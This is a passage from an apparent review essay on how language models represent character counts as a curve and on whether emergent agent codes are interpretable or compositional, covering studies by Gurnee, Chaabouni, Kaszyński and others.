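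The curve helps to explain how the model compares the count with the width. An attention head computes a query vector from the current token and attends most to the earlier tokens whose key vectors have a large dot product with it. Imagine the counts on a circle, with 2.4 degrees per character, and the widths on a matching circle. If the head rotates one of them by the equivalent of ε characters, the dot product for a count *i* and a width *k* is

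cos(2.4° × (*k* − *i* − ε))

It is largest when exactly ε characters remain, regardless of the width. If counts and widths lay on straight lines, the product *i* × *k* would grow with both and have no such peak.

With one circle, being ten characters off lowers the product only from 1 to 0.91. Averaging in the product from a second circle that turns five times as fast lowers the value to 0.21, so extra dimensions make the comparison more precise. But they also make the value rise again, to 0.65 at 30 characters off. Gurnee and colleagues found similar rebounds, which they call ringing, in the model and showed that these are expected when many distinguishable values share a few dimensions.

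In Claude, several heads perform such rotations with different offsets. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the relevant values. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In 91 per cent of comparisons on real text, this boundary ranked a position that needed a new line above one that didn't.

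The explanation also led to a successful prediction. Some of the heads respond to the marker "@@", which starts a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting it into ordinary text drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the model's prediction of a new line. Most of 180 other pairs of characters had only moderate effects.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the features and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. The ten features are accurate, but they turn a single rotation into many interactions between features, an added difficulty the researchers call a "complexity tax". The curve is simpler, but the researchers found it only by using the features. Their first attempts with probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Describing the curve also took a lot of manual work, and would be harder for a concept without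 an obvious scale.

Dictionaries of different sizes divided the count into similar ranges, contrary to the worry that larger dictionaries would divide it ever more finely. Some features did split, however, into versions for different line widths.

### Do open models count in the same way?

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats part of the study on models whose weights are public. The researchers wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of up to 150 characters, tested whether each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes to read the character count:

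| Model | Line breaks predicted | Variation in count explained by probe | Variation of averages in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 87% | 93.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 72% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 85% | 95.3% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 36% | 78.8% |

The models that predicted line breaks well had smooth, ordered curves. Pythia 410M predicted line breaks far better than the largest GPT-2, despite having fewer weights. Public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had features that peaked at different counts, as in Claude. Automatically written descriptions of these features often missed their role.

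The result supports the curve and the tiling but not the whole mechanism, because the researchers did not intervene on activations or examine attention heads. With only one line width, the number of characters used also determines the number remaining, so the curve could represent either. In three of the models, the curve made one turn in about 155 characters. This is close to the line width and would fit a representation of position relative to the end of the line.

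Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves for other quantities in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The averages for bracket depth and table column lay mostly along one dimension, those for code indentation needed two or three, and those for the size of numbers needed four or five and showed no clear order. The bracket result may not mean that the depths lie in order along a line. In the smaller Gemma model, depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions and depth 0 stood apart, and one distant point is enough to put most of the variation in one dimension even if the other points are in no order.

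### Can people read the symbols that agents invent?

When agents communicate in symbols, there is already a finite list of items to interpret, but the items may not mean anything a person would recognise. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) repeated an earlier experiment in which a sender used one of 100 symbols to tell a receiver which of two photographs was the target. The two photographs always showed different kinds of object, drawn from 463 kinds. In one version both agents saw the same two photographs, and in the other they saw different photographs of the same two kinds, to encourage them to name the kind.

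The researchers then tested the agents on vectors of random noise. The table shows success rates, where guessing would give 50 per cent:

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

The agents could succeed on noise even if their symbols described objects, because a shared detector for fur would also give some value for noise, and the agents could compare those values. The agents' representations are stronger evidence that the symbols ignored the objects. In the successful runs with the same photographs, the similarities between images in the sender's representation correlated at 0.98 with those in the receiver's, but at only 0.33 with those in the image-recognition network that supplied the input. Two avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's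 representation, while a cabin and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94.

On average, pictures of the same kind of object became less alike, the opposite of what categorical perception would produce, even though the channel had a finite alphabet. The symbols also depended on the pair. When Bouchacourt and Baroni swapped the target and the other item in pairs of noise vectors, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. A symbol may therefore have meant something like "the one with more of this property", which a dictionary matching symbols to objects would not capture.

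### Why a successful code can be arbitrary

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) calls a code semantically consistent if inputs that share a message are, on average, closer together than inputs in general. It explains why training agents to choose among candidates allows inconsistent codes, while training them to rebuild the input does not.

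Take four equally common inputs, the numbers 1 to 4, and two messages. In the reconstruction game, the best receiver answers with the average of the inputs that share the message, so the error is their variance. In the discrimination game with one distractor, chosen independently, the receiver succeeds if the distractor has a different message and otherwise guesses:

| Inputs that share a message | Reconstruction error | Discrimination success |
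|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 1 and 3; 2 and 4 | 1.00 | 75% |
| 1 and 4; 2 and 3 | 1.25 | 75% |

The variance of all four numbers is 1.25, so the last code is not semantically consistent. The first code scores much better than the others on reconstruction, but all three score equally on discrimination. With one distractor, the sender only has to minimise Σ *P*(*m*)², where *P*(*m*) is how often it uses message *m*. It can do this by using all messages equally often, even if it assigns them to inputs at random.

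The proof assumes a receiver that can learn any assignment of messages to inputs. Real networks can't, and their codes were less arbitrary than they could be under the theory. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on pictures of simple shapes and measured the variance among pictures that shared a message. After reconstruction training, this variance was 48 per cent lower than under a random assignment of the same messages. After discrimination training, it was 18 per cent lower. For handwritten digits, the reductions were 64 and 31 per cent.

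Closeness is also only a rough measure of meaning. The second code in the table separates odd from even numbers, a distinction a person could easily name. In the digit experiment, a third group of agents always had to distinguish the target from other digits. Their messages improved the most over a random assignment in identifying the digit, although the variance within a message was only 24 per cent lower than random. Using labels in the game can therefore produce readable messages without grouping the inputs that look most alike.

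### Making the messages about objects

In 2021, Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tried to get readable symbols without giving the agents any labels. A sender with 2,048 symbols described a photograph, and a receiver had to find it among 128. In some versions, the two agents saw the photograph with different cropping, colours and blurring during training, so that they could not rely on small details. The table shows success rates for agents with separate vision networks, where guessing would give 0.8 per cent:

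| Training | New photographs | New kinds of object | Noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical photographs | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Altered photographs | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |

The alterations eliminated communication about noise, but they also lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on familiar kinds of object and 19 on new ones. The photographs came from 1,000 equally common classes, so a sender that simply named the class would let the receiver succeed about 94 per cent of the time, more often than either pair in the table. The drop in accuracy was therefore avoidable, and high accuracy is possible with either a readable code or an opaque one.

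The agents' failure on noise is good evidence that they had stopped using the fine details that noise images also contain. It doesn't show that they named objects, because a code based on overall colour or layout might fail the same test. Dessì and colleagues describe the categories behind the agents' symbols as only partially interpretable.

### When a list helps and when it hides a continuum

A list is most useful to a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. The features in Claude showed that the model tracks line width separately from the character count, which the earlier probes had not shown. A list can also be the simplest description when the underlying states are separate. In the machine with 100 states, for example, swapping a few entries moved the network from one state to another.

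The same list misleads a reader who assumes every item is a category. In Llama, autoencoder features responded to individual days of the week. That fits the evidence that early layers represent days as separate states, but an autoencoder could also divide a completely filled ring into seven parts. Divisions that stay in place when the dictionary size changes would not prove that the states are separate either. The divisions of the character count stayed in place, although the averages for successive counts followed a curve without obvious breaks. A better sign of a continuum is that one feature's activation falls gradually as its neighbour's rises, with both active in between, and that real inputs produce these intermediate activations.

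The difference matters for anyone who uses features to monitor or steer a model. Switching off the feature for 35 to 55 characters damages one stretch of the curve but doesn't remove the model's ability to count. A monitor that relies on that feature would miss a count of 60.

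## Does a discrete code become compositional?

A researcher with a complete list of a code's symbols can read new messages only if the code is compositional, meaning that the symbols keep their meanings when they combine. According to Carmeli and colleagues, a key assumption of research on emergent communication is that a discrete channel with limited capacity helps compositional codes develop. The continuous signals in the Extremity Game fit this assumption, since they failed both tests for compositionality. But a code can have either property, discreteness or compositionality, without the other.

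### Four codes for coloured shapes

Suppose a sender describes objects that are red, green or blue, and square, round or triangular. Number the colours 0, 1 and 2 in that order, and do the same for the shapes. Here are two codes that use two digits per message:

| Code and colour | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, red | 00 | 01 | 02 |
| Compositional, green | 10 | 11 | 12 |
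| Compositional, blue | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Holistic, red | 00 | 12 | 21 |
| Holistic, green | 11 | 20 | 02 |
| Holistic, blue | 22 | 01 | 10 |

Both codes have a finite alphabet and a different message for every object. In the compositional code, the first digit gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so a receiver that has never seen a green circle can still interpret the message 11. In the holistic code, neither digit on its own carries any information about colour or shape.

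Suppose an object's colour *h* varies smoothly from red (−1) to green (1), and its shape *r* from square (−1) to round (1). A sender can describe the object by sending the point *h* × (1, 0) + *r* × (0, 1) = (*h*, *r*). This code is continuous, and it is also compositional because making an object greener by a given amount moves the point the same distance in the same direction, whatever its shape.

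Rotating the same point around (0, 0) by 90 degrees for each unit of its distance from (0, 0) gives a continuous but holistic code. Similar objects still get similar messages, and no two objects share one, but no fixed movement means "greener". For an object with *r* = 0, changing *h* from 0 to 0.5 moves the message by (0.35, 0.35), while changing it from 0.5 to 1 moves the message by (−0.35, 0.65).

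When a message describes two objects, adding vectors does not preserve which colour belongs to which shape. If each colour and each shape has its own vector, "red square and green circle" has the same sum as "green square and red circle". In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product as a solution. Let red and square both be (1, 0), and green and circle both be (0, 1). For each object, the sender multiplies every number in the colour's vector by every number in the shape's vector, which gives a table of four numbers, and then adds the tables. A red square and a green circle give a table with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), while a green square and a red circle give the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first column is the colour of the square, which is (1, 0), or red, in the first table and (0, 1), or green, in the second. A colour halfway between the two, (0.5, 0.5),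 can be read from the column in the same way, so a continuous code can have parts and a rule for combining them.

### Two measures of compositionality

Researchers rarely know the rules of a code that networks have invented, so they measure its regularity. The standard measure is topographic similarity, which is higher when similar objects get similar messages. It is the rank correlation, over all pairs of objects, between the number of attributes in which two objects differ and the number of edits needed to turn one message into the other.

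Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced positional disentanglement, which asks whether each position in the message is about one attribute only:

posdis = (1/*L*) Σ_*j* [*I*(*s_j*; *a*₁) − *I*(*s_j*; *a*₂)] / *H*(*s_j*)

Here *L* is the message length, *s_j* is the symbol in position *j*, and *H* is its entropy. That symbol carries the most information about attribute *a*₁ and the second most about attribute *a*₂.

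The nine objects form 36 pairs, of which 18 differ in one attribute and 18 in both. In the compositional code, two messages differ in as many digits as their objects differ in attributes, so topographic similarity is 1. Suppose the red square and the green circle swap messages. Four pairs that differ in one attribute then get messages that differ in two digits, and four pairs that differ in both get messages that differ in one. The correlation falls to (14² − 4²) / 18² = 0.56. After the swap, the first digit carries 0.973 bits about colour and 0.444 bits about shape. Its score is the difference between these divided by the digit's entropy of 1.585 bits, which is 0.33. The second digit scores the same, with the attributes reversed.

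| Code | Topographic similarity | Positional disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 1 | 1 |
| Compositional, two messages swapped | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Holistic | −1 | 0 |

The holistic code scores −1 because objects that differ in one attribute always get messages that differ in both digits. A random assignment of messages would score close to 0 on average. In the middle row, two exceptions among nine messages reduce positional disentanglement by two thirds, so a low score can come from a mostly compositional code.

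### Describing new combinations without a compositional code

Researchers usually want a compositional code because it can describe new combinations of familiar attributes. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether networks need a compositional code to do this. Their sender received an object with two to four attributes, each with 4 to 100 possible values, and sent a string of symbols. The receiver had to name every value from that string. The networks trained on 90 per cent of the combinations and then had to communicate about the rest.

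The networks got none of the new combinations right when the two attributes had ten values each, but 92.7 per cent right when they had 100 each. The larger number of training examples doesn't fully explain the difference, because accuracy fell to 22.8 per cent with 200 values per attribute and the same number of examples as with 100. Each value then appeared in training with about 45 values of the other attribute instead of 90. The networks seem to need to see each value in many combinations before they treat it as independent.

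The codes that handled new combinations well were not especially compositional. Chaabouni and colleagues correlated accuracy on new combinations with three measures of compositionality in 141 settings, and found at least one significant correlation in only four of them, about as many as chance would produce. This evidence is limited because, with ten runs per setting, only correlations of about 0.8 or higher reach significance. Stronger evidence comes from the range of scores within one setting, where codes with over 98 per cent accuracy on new combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 in positional disentanglement and from 0.11 to 0.64 in topographic similarity.

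One of these codes, with a disentanglement of 0.70, was partly regular. The receiver could identify the first attribute 89 per cent of the time from the third symbol alone, and the other attribute 68 per cent of the time from the second symbol alone. The first symbol carried some information about both attributes, and adding it to either of the other symbols raised accuracy on the relevant attribute to 100 per cent. In another code, with a disentanglement of 0.05, no single symbol was enough to identify either attribute more than 8 per cent of the time. Both codes were over 99 per cent accurate on new combinations.

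When Chaabouni and colleagues froze successful senders and trained new receivers to understand them, the receivers did learn the more compositional codes faster. The correlation between positional disentanglement and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original type, but only 0.35 for a simpler type of network. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), Kharitonov and Baroni use hand-designed codes to dispute a general link between compositionality and learning speed. The advantage may therefore depend on the type of receiver and on which holistic codes the compositional ones are compared with.

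### A channel can be too narrow

A compositional code saves memory but can need longer messages. *Capacity, Bandwidth, and Compositionality in Emergent Language Learning* (Resnick, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of five shapes in five colours. A holistic code needs 25 memory entries, one per combination, and 5 bits per message. A compositional code needs only ten entries, but its messages take 6 bits, 3 for the shape and 3 for the colour.

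They expected compositional codes to develop only within a certain range of network sizes and channel capacities. With too few parameters or too few bits, the encoder and decoder would fail to communicate, and a network with too many parameters would memorise the combinations of attributes. To test this, they trained encoders and decoders of various sizes on objects with six attributes of ten values each, using messages of 19 to 25 bits. Distinguishing the million possible objects takes at least 20 bits, but a code that keeps the attributes in separate bits needs 24.

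The results supported the lower limits. The smallest networks that could do the task succeeded only when the channel was wide enough for a compositional code, while larger ones also managed with fewer bits, where the code had to mix attributes. In the best runs with 24 bits, the code was perfectly compositional. But Resnick and colleagues did not find the upper limit, even with about 1.5 million parameters. Only a few large networks memorised, including one with 971,400 parameters that got every training example right and every validation example wrong.

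Later work sometimes presents the whole range as established. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) cites Resnick and colleagues as showing that too much capacity allows memorisation that bypasses compositional structure, and uses this to justify a narrow channel. The experiment found instead that a narrow channel can make a compositional code impossible. The extra four bits also depend on the alphabet, because they are needed only when ten values have to be written in binary digits, which they don't fit neatly. With an alphabet of ten symbols, a six-symbol message would be enough for either kind of code.

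### How noise can help

Noise can favour a compositional code if the receiver gets credit for partly correct answers. In the example of nine objects, suppose noise changes each digit with a probability of 0.1. With either code, the message arrives intact 81 per cent of the time. In the compositional code, each changed digit makes one attribute wrong, so the receiver gets an average of 0.2 attributes wrong per message. In the holistic code, a single changed digit makes both attributes wrong, and the average is 0.37. A game that rewards only completely correct answers would favour neither code.

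*Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases In The Emergence Of Compositional Communication* (Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. If the penalty grows with the number of wrong attributes and noise is below a limit that depends on the alphabet, compositional codes are the best of all codes that give every object its own message. The proof assumes that there are exactly as many symbols as values and that the receiver already knows the code.

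They dropped these assumptions in their experiments. A sender saw pictures of four shapes in four colours and described each with two symbols from an alphabet of five. Across 100 runs, the average topographic similarity was 0.79 without noise and 0.87 at a noise level of 0.1. With more noise, both topographic similarity and accuracy fell.

The score of 0.79 without noise suggests that something other than noise had already made the codes fairly compositional. The receiver had one output for colour and another for shape, and training corrected each separately. When Kuciński and colleagues replaced colour and shape with two arbitrary labels that mixed them, the networks developed codes that were compositional for the new labels and not for colour and shape. The form of the answer therefore mostly determined which attributes the codes were compositional for. Kuciński and colleagues argue from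 this result that a code can be compositional only with respect to a particular set of attributes, and that something in the data or the training has to determine which ones.

High scores didn't mean the networks could describe new combinations. When the researchers left out one colour for each shape during training, the messages for the missing combinations did not follow the pattern of the others. They fitted the pattern much better after about 50 more training updates on the full set.

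### Symbols and sketches for numbers

Mihai and colleagues made one of the few comparisons between a discrete and a continuous channel in the same game. Their networks communicated numbers of dots using either strings of symbols or line drawings. Neither kind of message had reusable parts, and the networks had no systematic way to signal numbers left out of training, whether those were larger than the training numbers or fell between two of them.

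With five-symbol messages about the training numbers, the receiver chose correctly 94 to 96 per cent of the time, whether the alphabet had 3 symbols or 100. Changing the alphabet size within this range did not make the code compositional.

Mihai and colleagues suggest that the numbers are part of the reason no compositional code emerged. A red square has a colour and a shape, but a number is a position on a single scale and has no obvious parts. To invent something like "twenty-three", the networks would have to divide the scale into tens and units, and nothing in the task suggested that division. Most of the experiments also used only five numbers, so a separate signal for each was good enough. The researchers report similar results with numbers up to 20, where a compositional code would have had a greater advantage. Three runs per condition are too few to show whether symbols make such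 a code slightly more likely, but symbols clearly weren't enough to produce one.

### Learning concepts before phrases

Carmeli and colleagues obtained almost perfectly compositional codes with *CTD*, which trains the sender in two stages. In the first, the sender sees several objects that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square, and describes only that property. In the second, it describes whole objects with the same codebook.

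They measured the result by finding the best one-to-one match between symbols and concepts, and calculating how often the symbols agree with it. The table compares networks that learned in two stages with networks that started on whole objects, and with networks that never trained on whole objects at all:

| Objects | Accuracy, second stage only | Accuracy, both stages | Accuracy, first stage only | Match, second stage only | Match, both stages |
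|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attributes as one-hot vectors | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Pictures of shapes | 26% | 99% | 81% | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 81% | 89% | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| QR codes | 98% | 95% | 48% | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The networks in the third column of figures had learned only single concepts, yet they could combine them to describe whole objects. This is the strongest evidence among these experiments that symbols kept their meanings when combined. The QR codes contained the same kind of information as the one-hot vectors, but no part of a QR code corresponds to a property. With QR codes, the networks reached 98 per cent accuracy using a code that had little to do with the properties, so a codebook alone does not produce compositionality.

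Compositionality depended largely on showing the sender sets of objects that shared one property. When the sender saw only one object at a time in the first stage, compositionality fell almost to the level of a random code. The researchers also supplied much of the structure by choosing which objects to group, setting the number of codebook entries to the number of concepts, and making each message as long as the description it had to convey. The networks therefore learned to combine concepts that people had already separated. The results on photographs of everyday scenes were less conclusive.

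### Two agents or four

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) gave networks less help with the concepts. Senders watched videos of a ball sliding down a ramp and bouncing, and a receiver had to say which of two balls was more elastic and which had more friction. Each property had five levels, but the senders never received these as labels. With two agents, each ball's description had two symbols from an alphabet of five, so there were 25 possible messages for the 25 combinations of elasticity and friction.

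Of 80 runs with two agents, 43 (54 per cent) produced codes with a positional disentanglement above 0.4, the threshold for calling them compositional. On combinations left out of training, these codes reached 79.3 per cent accuracy, against 75.9 per cent for the others. With four agents, each seeing a quarter of the video frames, all 80 runs produced compositional codes. Their positional disentanglement averaged 0.999, and accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent.

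Kaszyński attributes the improvement to the number of agents and not to the longer messages, because a single sender produced compositional codes in only 35 per cent of 20 runs. The paper describes the single sender's capacity as matched, but it used four symbols, which allow 625 messages, while four agents with two symbols each used eight, which allow 390,625. (One table in the paper also lists the single-sender control as having two agents.) A single sender with eight symbols would be a fairer control. Another control in the paper is more informative. When the four agents received random frames instead of consecutive ones, all 20 runs were still compositional, so the agents did not specialise merely because one saw the slide and another saw the bounce.

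The disentanglement scores are also not comparable with those of Chaabouni and colleagues, because Kaszyński divides by the information that a position carries about its main attribute instead of by the position's entropy. This raises the score of the nine-object code with two swapped messages from 0.33 to 0.54, which puts it above the threshold. With this divisor, a position that carries very little information can still score close to 1 if all of that information is about one attribute.

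Kaszyński got better evidence by intervening on the messages. Kaszyński froze a sender with a compositional code and trained a new receiver to say whether one ball's elasticity was greater than another's friction. Erasing the two symbols relevant to this question reduced accuracy by 14.7 and 15.2 percentage points, while erasing the two irrelevant ones reduced it by 0.4 and 2.9. The receiver was therefore using separate parts of the message for separate properties.

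With real videos of falling objects, more compositional codes did not bring better communication. The share of runs that produced a compositional code rose from 30 per cent with two agents to 90 per cent with four, but accuracy on both properties together was 55.0 per cent with two and 52.8 per cent with four.

### Do the measures favour symbols?

Positional disentanglement suits strings, which have separate positions, better than vectors, which can encode an attribute along any direction. If a code places the nine coloured shapes on a plane, with the colour's number as the first coordinate and the shape's number as the second, and each coordinate counts as a position, the score is 1. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees makes each coordinate equally informative about colour and shape. The score then drops to 0, although a receiver can undo the rotation with its first layer of weights. Topographic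 similarity, measured with straight-line distances, is 0.63 before and after the rotation. It is below 1 only because red is further from blue than from green on the plane, while all colours count as equally different in the measure.

The measures disagree even on discrete codes. The two-stage code for objects with five attributes had a perfect match between symbols and concepts, but its positional disentanglement was only 0.05 because its symbols could appear in any order. Its score on a related measure that ignores order was 0.98. Chaabouni and colleagues found that this order-free measure and topographic similarity both fall as the channel gets wider. They regard this as a flaw because a good measure should depend on the code, not the channel. This effect may partly explain why an experiment finds more compositional codes in narrower channels.

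Carmeli and colleagues rule out continuous compositional codes, arguing that a continuous channel prevents a discrete language from emerging, "let alone compositional one". This makes discreteness part of the definition of compositionality, so we can't ask whether discreteness helps a code become compositional. The definition is too narrow, because tensor products can be continuous and are compositional in the ordinary sense.

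Kaszyński compared discrete and continuous channels in a game about collisions with four agents and 20 runs per condition. Replacing each symbol with five continuous numbers made little difference to accuracy. Erasing part of a message affected one property more selectively with symbols (0.807) than with continuous numbers (0.722), and training collapsed in five of the continuous runs but none of the discrete ones. These results suggest a modest advantage for symbols, although the erasures weren't equivalent, because they set numbers to zero, which is an ordinary value in the continuous messages but never a valid symbol in the discrete ones.

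### Is a narrow channel the cause?

The experiments give little support to the idea that compositional codes develop because the channel is narrow. With large sets of objects, Chaabouni and colleagues' networks could not even learn the training examples unless there were more messages than objects. The smallest channel that worked had on average 5.9 times as many messages as objects, and much wider channels did not reduce accuracy on new combinations. In Kuciński and colleagues' experiments, training was less stable with exactly 16 messages for the 16 kinds of object than with 25. With 64 messages, topographic similarity still reached 0.88, though this required more noise.

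Kaszyński's results are mixed. A single sender with 625 messages produced a compositional code less often than the two agents with 25 (35 against 54 per cent), but this difference could easily be due to chance, and the widest channel gave the most compositional codes. The single sender was also more accurate on new combinations (87.1 per cent) than the two agents were when their code was compositional (79.3 per cent).

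Replacing the listeners had a clearer effect. Kaszyński trained senders with three receivers at once and restarted all the receivers from scratch every 40 passes through the data. Without this procedure, only 20 per cent of the two-agent runs were compositional. The procedure is a form of iterated learning, like the successive generations in the colour simulations of Carlsson and colleagues, and it favours codes that newcomers learn quickly. Boldt and Mortensen argue that iterated learning may be enough to explain compositionality, and that this casts doubt on studies that credit other causes without accounting for it. It was not enough by itself in Kaszyński's game, where nearly half of the two-agent runs still ended with holistic codes.

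Group size may be a further pressure. Galke and colleagues review evidence that larger groups of people develop more systematic languages, probably because nobody can remember a different set of expressions for every partner. The first study to find a benefit among networks used a continuous channel, and its larger groups developed less idiosyncratic codes. Two later studies with discrete channels found no benefit from group size alone, although one found a benefit when the networks also learned at different speeds. Galke and colleagues suspect this is because most networks have enough memory to store every partner's habits. They propose limiting that memory so that a network can't store a separate message for every meaning, while keeping the channel's capacity larger than the memory's.
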